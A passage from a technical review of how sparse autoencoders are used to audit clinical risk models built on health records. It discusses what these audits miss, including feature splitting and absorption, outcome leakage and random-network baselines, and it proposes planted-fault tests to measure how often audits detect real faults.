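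A concept that doesn't recur may have split into several dimensions. Before discarding a kidney-related concept, for example, the auditor can jointly remove all the dimensions in each run that fire mainly on kidney-related tokens, then compare the change in the score across runs. If the combined effect is similar in every run, the finding that the model relies on kidney-related information still holds, even though the individual dimensions don't recur.

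## What concept audits miss and what simpler checks find

A concept that recurs in every training run still describes only part of the model's hidden state. To estimate how much the SAE leaves out, an auditor can predict the same outcome once from the hidden states and once from the SAE activations, then compare the accuracy. Sainsbury and colleagues did this for FlatASCEND at layer 6, using simple regressions on averages over each patient's tokens.

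### What the activations predict less well

The gap between the SAE activations and the hidden states is widest for length of stay. On the INSPECT records, the SAE activations reached an R² of 0.133, compared with 0.673 for the hidden states. R² is the share of the variation between patients that the predictions account for, and it is negative when the predictions are worse than predicting the average for every patient. The figures below use each patient's whole record.

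| Inputs to the regression | AUROC for death | R² for length of stay |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, 16 active dimensions per token | 0.929 | 0.133 |
| SAE, 64 active | 0.938 | 0.069 |
| SAE, 128 active | 0.960 | −0.152 |
| Original hidden states | 0.811 | 0.673 |

Sainsbury and colleagues suggest that the SAE keeps large activations, which represent events such as a high troponin result, and drops the many small ones that together encode quantities. Allowing more active dimensions widens the gap, so they argue that having too few is not the only cause. They conclude that SAE activations are suited to discrete events and hidden states to continuous quantities.

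Overfitting seems a likelier reason for the widening. The decoder only adds vectors, so a linear regression on the averaged activations can reproduce any linear regression on the averaged rebuilt states. Those rebuilt states get more accurate as more dimensions fire, and they already explain 94% of the variance with 32 active. The R² of −0.152 with 128 active is therefore probably due to the regression overfitting with 3,072 inputs, not to the dictionary losing information about length of stay. Fitting the regression to the rebuilt states, which have only 384 coordinates, would help test this. Antal and colleagues fitted their depression classifier to rebuilt states, and its AUROC was only 0.012 lower than with the original states.

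An auditor needs to know which explanation is right. If the rebuilt states lack the information, the part of a risk score that depends on it falls into the unexplained remainder. If the information is present but spread thinly over hundreds of dimensions, the contributions still add up to the score, though no short list of concepts will describe it.

### Whole stays and early windows

The SAE activations predict death better than the hidden states do when the prediction uses whole records, but not when it uses only early events. The table gives AUROCs for death for both, and for token counts, a baseline that uses only how often each token occurs and doesn't involve the model.

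| Records used | SAE activations | Hidden states | Token counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-IV, first 48 hours | 0.836 | 0.914 | 0.864 |
| MIMIC-IV, whole stay | 0.997 | 0.975 | 0.945 |
| eICU, first 48 hours | 0.871 | 0.880 | 0.827 |
| eICU, whole stay | 0.998 | 0.967 | 0.855 |
| INSPECT, one year of records, three-year outcome | 0.697 | 0.800 | 0.785 |

By the end of a stay, a dying patient's record contains comfort-care orders and the withdrawal of treatment. A dimension that fires on these events separates patients who died from survivors almost perfectly because it detects the outcome. No doctor or model can predict death at admission with an AUROC of 0.998.

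The death token may also have helped. Sainsbury and colleagues excluded it from the token counts, but they don't report excluding it from the sequences that produced the hidden states. If it stayed in, one SAE dimension could detect it, and the regression could rely almost entirely on that dimension. That would also explain why the SAE outperforms the hidden states only on whole records, since a rare and decisive token is easier to detect in its own dimension than when mixed across 384 coordinates.

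The 48-hour window removes most of this, but it still includes the entire stay of a patient who dies at hour 30 unless the auditor excludes such patients. On eICU, the remaining gap between the SAE and the hidden states is only 0.009, and their 95% intervals overlap almost completely (0.843 to 0.903 for the SAE, 0.857 to 0.903 for the hidden states). On MIMIC-IV, the SAE scores 0.078 lower than the hidden states and does worse than counting tokens. The INSPECT comparison includes only 41 deaths, so its figures are rough.

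These regressions are all crude. A small network trained to pool FlatASCEND's hidden states reached 0.868 on INSPECT for the same one-year and three-year windows, although with a different split of patients and 79 deaths. The hidden states therefore seem to contain more predictive information than either column of the table suggests, and a list of concepts would have to account for that information too.

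Token counts are worth including in any audit. A logistic regression on them gives one coefficient per token, so an event that reveals the outcome would probably rank near the top without any SAE, as brain death did for Ramadan and colleagues.

### Splitting and absorption

A dictionary can also keep the information about a broad concept but spread it over several narrower dimensions, which can mislead an auditor. This is called feature splitting, and Matryoshka SAEs try to reduce it. It can leave no dimension for the broad concept itself. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of separate dimensions for commas, full stops and question marks, with none for punctuation in general. A clinical dictionary might likewise have dimensions for insulin, high glucose and visits to a diabetes clinic, but none for diabetes. If diabetes added 0.30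 to the risk score, split equally among six dimensions, each would add only 0.05, possibly too little for any of them to reach the auditor's list of important concepts.

Absorption is harder to notice because the broad dimension still exists. Suppose 1,000 patients have diabetes, and 200 of them also have kidney complications. The dimension an auditor named "diabetes" fires in 780 of the 800 patients without kidney complications, but in only 10 of the 200 with them. In the other 190, a narrower dimension for diabetic kidney disease fires instead. An auditor who checks only overall recall would see 79% (790 of 1,000) and could miss that recall is 5% among the patients with kidney complications, who are the most likely to die.

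Sparsity produces this arrangement for the same reason it produced a single cardiorenal pattern rather than one pattern for each failing organ. One dimension for diabetes with kidney complications has a lower penalty than two dimensions and can reconstruct the hidden state equally well. The SAE also never needs a direction for the complication alone, because nobody has diabetic kidney disease without diabetes.

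*A is for Absorption* (2024) demonstrates absorption with four artificial features, one of which can fire only when another does. The SAE learned a dimension for the broader feature that did not fire when the narrower one was present, and the decoder direction for the narrower feature became the sum of both features' directions. The paper also proves that absorption lowers the training loss in this kind of hierarchy, so better training won't necessarily remove it.

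In language models, the gaps can be arbitrary. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for SAEs, describes a dimension for words starting with S that may fire on 95% of them but not on an unpredictable 5%. The absorption is often only partial, and the broad dimension still fires weakly. An auditor who counts any positive activation as firing would miss this, so it helps to compare activation strengths as well.

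Too much sparsity can also have the opposite effect and erase the narrow concepts. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, analyse a family of related features, *k* of which are active at once. Each shares a common direction and adds a part of its own with length α. If every active dimension costs λ, one shared dimension becomes cheaper than *k* separate ones when:

λ > α²*k*/(*k* − 1)

Suppose a patient has two complications of diabetes, each adding a part of length 0.5. Two separate dimensions incur a penalty of 2λ and leave no error. One shared dimension incurs a penalty of only λ but leaves an error of 2 × 0.25, or 0.5, so it gives a lower total once λ exceeds 0.5. With three complications, the threshold drops to 0.375. As λ increases, the patients with the most complications are therefore the first to lose the details that distinguish them. In simulations that matched its assumptions,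 the formula predicted the λ at which sharing becomes better to within 15% in all 30 cases, but real clinical data will match those assumptions less closely.

Diagnosis codes are prone to absorption because the ICD is a hierarchy. Every patient with E11.2, type 2 diabetes with kidney complications, also belongs to E11. The UK Biobank model uses only three-character codes, but combinations of diseases create similar nesting. Its dimension for reflux with gastritis fires in 19,291 participants. If the same dictionary has a general dimension for reflux, an auditor should check whether that general dimension fails to fire in those people.

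A dimension that misses some patients with the condition it is named for also gives misleading estimates of that condition's effect. Suppose a risk model adds 0.5 to the score for diabetes and another 0.7 for kidney complications. Removing the "diabetes" dimension lowers the score by 0.5 in 790 patients but leaves it unchanged in the other 190, for whom the narrower dimension fires instead. The auditor would wrongly conclude that the model ignores diabetes in its sickest patients, and would attribute 1.2 points to kidney complications instead of 0.7. Similarly, suppressing an artefact through a dimension with such gaps would leave the artefact's effect in place wherever a narrower dimension covers it.

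Calculating recall separately for each subcode would expose the gap in this example, because recall is 97.5% for patients without complications and 5% for patients with them. Another test adds dimensions one at a time to a small classifier for diabetes, as *SAEBench* does to detect splitting. Here, accepting a patient when either dimension fires would raise recall from 79% to 98%, a clear sign that the first dimension was incomplete.

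New designs may reduce the problem. In *Tree SAE*, Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026) arrange dimensions in parent–child pairs and constrain both when they activate and how they reconstruct the hidden state. Their SAE learned hierarchies in language models much better than existing designs did. It still needs testing on patient records, where the rarest branches of the tree may have only a few dozen patients.

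### Why an empty list of suspects proves little

An SAE may have no dimension for a rare pattern. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial hidden states from 3,200 known directions in a space of 100 coordinates, with about 20 active at a time. The frequency of the directions ranged from about 6% to one in 300,000. They gave each SAE the correct dictionary size and number of active dimensions. Three of the four SAE designs recovered 7% to 9% of the directions, although they explained about 71% of the variance. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered directions were among the most frequent.

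When every direction was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of the 3,200 directions and BatchTopK recovered only three. But TopK is not safe in general, since it failed almost completely in one of Choi and colleagues' artificial settings. Both studies use simulated data, and some clinical SAEs rebuild their hidden states far better than 71%. The figures suggest that a clinical dictionary may miss rare directions, but they don't estimate how many.

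Dimensions may also follow what staff record more closely than the underlying disease. Schuster (2024), in *Can sparse autoencoders make sense of gene expression latent variable models?*, simulated gene activity with several levels of hidden causes. SAEs recovered the observed variables and their immediate causes almost perfectly, but no single dimension represented the original causes. SAEs were not significantly better at this than older methods such as principal component analysis. In a hospital, the observed variables correspond to creatinine results or codes, and the faulty process an auditor wants to find may lie several steps behind them.

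An audit can miss a harmful shortcut because the dictionary lacks the concept, splits it or absorbs it into a narrower dimension, or because the concept's label sounds harmless. Finding no suspect concepts therefore gives little reassurance without an estimate of how often the audit detects faults that exist. Suppose half of 1,000 models have a harmful shortcut and the audit never raises a false alarm. If it detects 30% of the shortcuts, 850 models pass, and 350 of those (41%) still have one. If it detects 90%, 550 models pass, and 50 of those (9%) have one.

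### Coordinates, input attribution and a bar chart

The simplest alternative to an SAE is to use the coordinates of the hidden state directly. Antal and colleagues found that simple rules fitted thresholded coordinates slightly better than SAE dimensions (median scores of 0.751 and 0.699). But the thresholded coordinates, with slightly fewer active per token, reconstructed the hidden state far too poorly to account for a risk score.

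The medians also don't show how well the best dimensions perform. For the top tenth of SAE dimensions, some accompanying disease was at least 67 percentage points more or less common than expected from the diagnoses alone, compared with at least 20 points for the top tenth of coordinates. Specific combinations such as reflux with gastritis are therefore much easier to find in the SAE. Principal components did worse than the coordinates on both measures, with a median rule score of 0.636 and a cutoff of 11 points for the top tenth.

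Input attribution scores each measurement by its influence on the prediction, without examining the hidden state. Yeo and colleagues compared several such methods with their Temporal Island SAE. For each method, they took the top-ranked 10% to 50% of measurements, replaced each with the patient's nearest value in time for the same variable, and recorded the average change in the prediction. A larger change means the method found measurements the model uses. The table shows averages over three outcomes and two databases.

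| Audited model | Temporal Island SAE | Rescaled gradients (TSR) | Integrated gradients | Attention weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.086 | 0.063 | 0.060 | 0.053 |
| Pretrained transformer | 0.076 | 0.054 | 0.051 | 0.019 |
| HyMaTE | 0.097 | 0.062 | 0.049 | 0.051 |
| BAT | 0.043 | 0.037 | 0.031 | – |
| STraTS | 0.016 | 0.071 | 0.067 | 0.016 |

The SAE did best on four of the five models. The network that selects the important concepts doesn't fully explain this, because applying the same selection to the raw hidden states gave a change of only 0.038. On STraTS, whose layers make the vectors for different measurements similar, the SAE was not much better than a random ranking (0.007). When STraTS predicted deaths in MIMIC-IV, a method that learns which measurements to mask reached 0.204, compared with 0.016 for the SAE.

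Even on the plain transformer, the SAE scored lower than the two gradient methods for one outcome, a long stay in MIMIC-III (0.041 versus about 0.050). The SAE agreed best with a standard severity score only on the plain transformer, and at least one attribution method beat it on each of the other four models. An auditor who relied on one method would have missed a good deal on at least one of these models, so it makes sense to run an attribution method alongside the SAE. Attribution needs no dictionary or concept names, so an auditor can spot a leak directly when a comfort-care order gets the highest score.

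Some faults can be found without the model. The 1 July dimension is the best catch in the UK Biobank atlas, but a bar chart of diagnosis dates would probably have exposed the placeholder date in a few minutes. The 5.1 million diagnoses average about 14,000 per day of the year. If a tenth of the 1.38 million self-reported entries fell on 1 July, that day would have at least 138,000. The SAE adds evidence that the model represents the date separately, which the chart can't show. For note templates, too, plain deletion came close to CAST's best result.

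*Current validation practice undermines surgical AI development* (2025) recommends several such checks for models used in surgery. Clinicians flag inputs that could not plausibly cause the outcome but may accompany it because of how staff work. Analysts then tabulate those inputs against the outcome, compare subgroups, and alter the inputs to see whether the predictions change. These checks also apply to health records, and a hospital can do most of them without access to the model's hidden states.

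### Random networks and probing benchmarks

SAE dimensions can look meaningful even when the audited model has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. A language model described a sample of dimensions from each SAE and used the descriptions to judge which tokens had activated them. In many settings, especially with larger models, its judgments scored similarly for the trained models and the random copies.

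A random network can produce readable dimensions because it gives the same word a similar vector each time. The scores dropped to about chance only when each word got a new random vector at every occurrence. Coded records are even more prone to this problem because each token is already a clinical concept. An untrained UK Biobank model would probably also produce hundreds of dimensions that each detect one diagnosis perfectly.

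Heap and colleagues also found a measure that does distinguish trained models from random ones. In trained models, dimensions fire on a wider range of tokens in later layers, whereas in random models they mostly fire on only one or a few. FlatASCEND shows the trained pattern, since hardly any of its layer-6 dimensions fire on only one token type. Testing a copy with random weights would show how much of this comes from training, and the model is small enough that the test would take little compute.

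A separate concern is that an SAE can score well even when its decoder directions stay close to their random starting points. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on a trained language model, keeping each decoder direction at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point. These restricted SAEs did about as well as ordinary ones on the accuracy of descriptions (0.87 against 0.90), on predicting a topic from one dimension (0.69 against 0.72) and on editing facts in the model (0.73 against 0.72).

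This result is less damning than it first appears, because a direction at a cosine of 0.8 can still get 36% of its squared length from training. With fixed random directions, the variance explained fell from 0.85 to 0.58, and the editing score fell from above 0.72 to about 0.6. Topic prediction hardly suffered, so doing well on it doesn't show that a dictionary is good. In UK Biobank, simple rules fitted random directions far worse than SAE dimensions, which suggests that rule scores are harder to inflate, though the partly restricted SAE would be a tougher comparison than random directions. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a critique of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as a verdict against SAEs.

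*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) tested whether SAE activations help classify text by known properties, and later papers cite it as evidence that these activations are no better than ordinary supervised methods. FlatASCEND's 48-hour results point the same way for clinical data. *Position* (2025) replies that such tests begin with a concept the researcher already has in mind, while SAEs are strongest at finding concepts nobody thought to look for. One of its examples is discovering spurious correlations in existing health models.

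The argument that SAEs are good at discovery fits the clinical evidence fairly well. If an auditor already suspects an artefact, such as a template, a supervised method is more direct. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025) learns a direction in the hidden state from a few examples that contain the suspected artefact, then uses it to find more examples, and applies this method to four medical tasks. An SAE is worth using when it turns up a possible fault that nobody suspected, which the auditor can then confirm by simpler means. But the argument for discovery needs its own evidence, because a few striking discoveries don't show how many faults the method missed.

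Auditors can't yet use benchmarks to choose an SAE either. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, trained four slightly different Matryoshka designs three times each and scored them on 34 measures. Only seven measures showed differences between designs that clearly exceeded the random variation between runs, and four of those measured only reconstruction. The most dependable of the other three was a probing test expanded from five datasets to 113.

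### Tests with planted faults

The direct way to estimate an audit's detection rate is to plant faults and count how many the auditor finds. General SAE research has a test of this kind, called spurious correlation removal. Researchers train a classifier on biased data, for example data in which all the doctors are male, then remove the SAE dimensions most associated with the unwanted attribute and measure how much of the bias disappears. On a scale where 1 means complete removal, Chanin got an average score of 0.17 for one widely used SAE after removing ten dimensions and 0.35 after removing 500.

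The score is a poor guide to the quality of an SAE. When the score used 500 dimensions, it got worse the longer the SAE trained. On artificial data with known features, removing many dimensions even gave worse SAEs better scores. The score also relies on only two datasets, and Chanin advises against using it to evaluate SAEs. Planting a bias is still a sound idea, but the recorded outcome of an audit should be whether a person found the fault.

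Medical imaging offers better test data. In *SpurBreast*, Won, De Neve and colleagues (2025) searched more than 100 properties of breast MRI scans and built datasets around two that can act as shortcuts: the strength of the scanner's magnet, which affects the whole image, and the image's orientation. They also provide versions without the shortcuts, so researchers know which models should not have learned them. Even in imaging, tracing a shortcut to the model's internal parts is new. *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026) found no earlier study that had done so for a medical vision transformer.

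Judging a candidate shortcut is also hard to automate. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* describes an AI agent that is given a row of chest X-rays with the active region marked and told to judge only the marked structure. A chest drain counts as a spurious cue for a collapsed lung because doctors insert drains to treat the condition. If researchers planted a fault, they could check the agent's verdicts against a known answer.

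Comparable tests of SAE audits on health records seem to be missing, although they would be easy to run:

1. Add a meaningless order code to the training records of 60% of the patients who died and 5% of the survivors.
2. Train the risk model, and confirm that deleting the code changes its scores.
3. Train an SAE on the model, and ask an auditor who doesn't know about the code to list suspect concepts.
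4. Repeat with other faults and with some clean models, to measure false alarms as well.

If the auditor found 14 of 20 planted faults, the estimated detection rate would be 70%, with a 95% interval of about 46% to 88%. A new code is probably the easiest kind of fault to find, because it can get its own dimension at the input layer. Placeholder dates or a template that only one ward uses would be a better test. A second auditor should also check the same models using only token counts, input attribution and the raw data. If that person found as many faults in less time, the hospital would have little reason to pay for an SAE.

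### Questions that need other evidence

**Calibration.** Adding 1 to every patient's score raises the predicted risk for a patient with a score of −2 from 12% to 27%. A concept audit would give the same results before and after this change, because every activation, contribution and ranking stays the same. To find the error, the hospital has to group its own recent patients by predicted risk and compare each group's average prediction with its death rate.

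An SAE can help explain how a model predicts its label, but even a perfect explanation cannot show whether the label matches the condition that doctors care about. In the UK Biobank depression study, which counted drug switches, someone who tried two drugs without success and then gave up is a negative case. So is someone who waited four months before starting the next drug, if that left fewer than the two required switches. To find such errors, psychiatrists would have to review a sample of positive and negative cases.

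**Undiagnosed patients.** Missing diagnosis codes can bias both the risk model and its audit. If poorer patients with kidney disease rarely get a blood test, a model trained on codes will rate them as low risk, and its predictions will look accurate when checked against the same codes. An auditor who matches dimensions to those codes will make the same error. To find missed cases, the hospital could test a random sample of patients for kidney disease, including those no doctor had thought to test.

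A model with sensible concepts may still help no one if staff ignore its alerts or already know which patients are in danger. Finding out whether it helps requires a trial that compares wards with and without the alert. The audit's benefit also needs testing. Antal and colleagues say that only a study with clinicians as readers could show whether their descriptions improve model review compared with simpler summaries.
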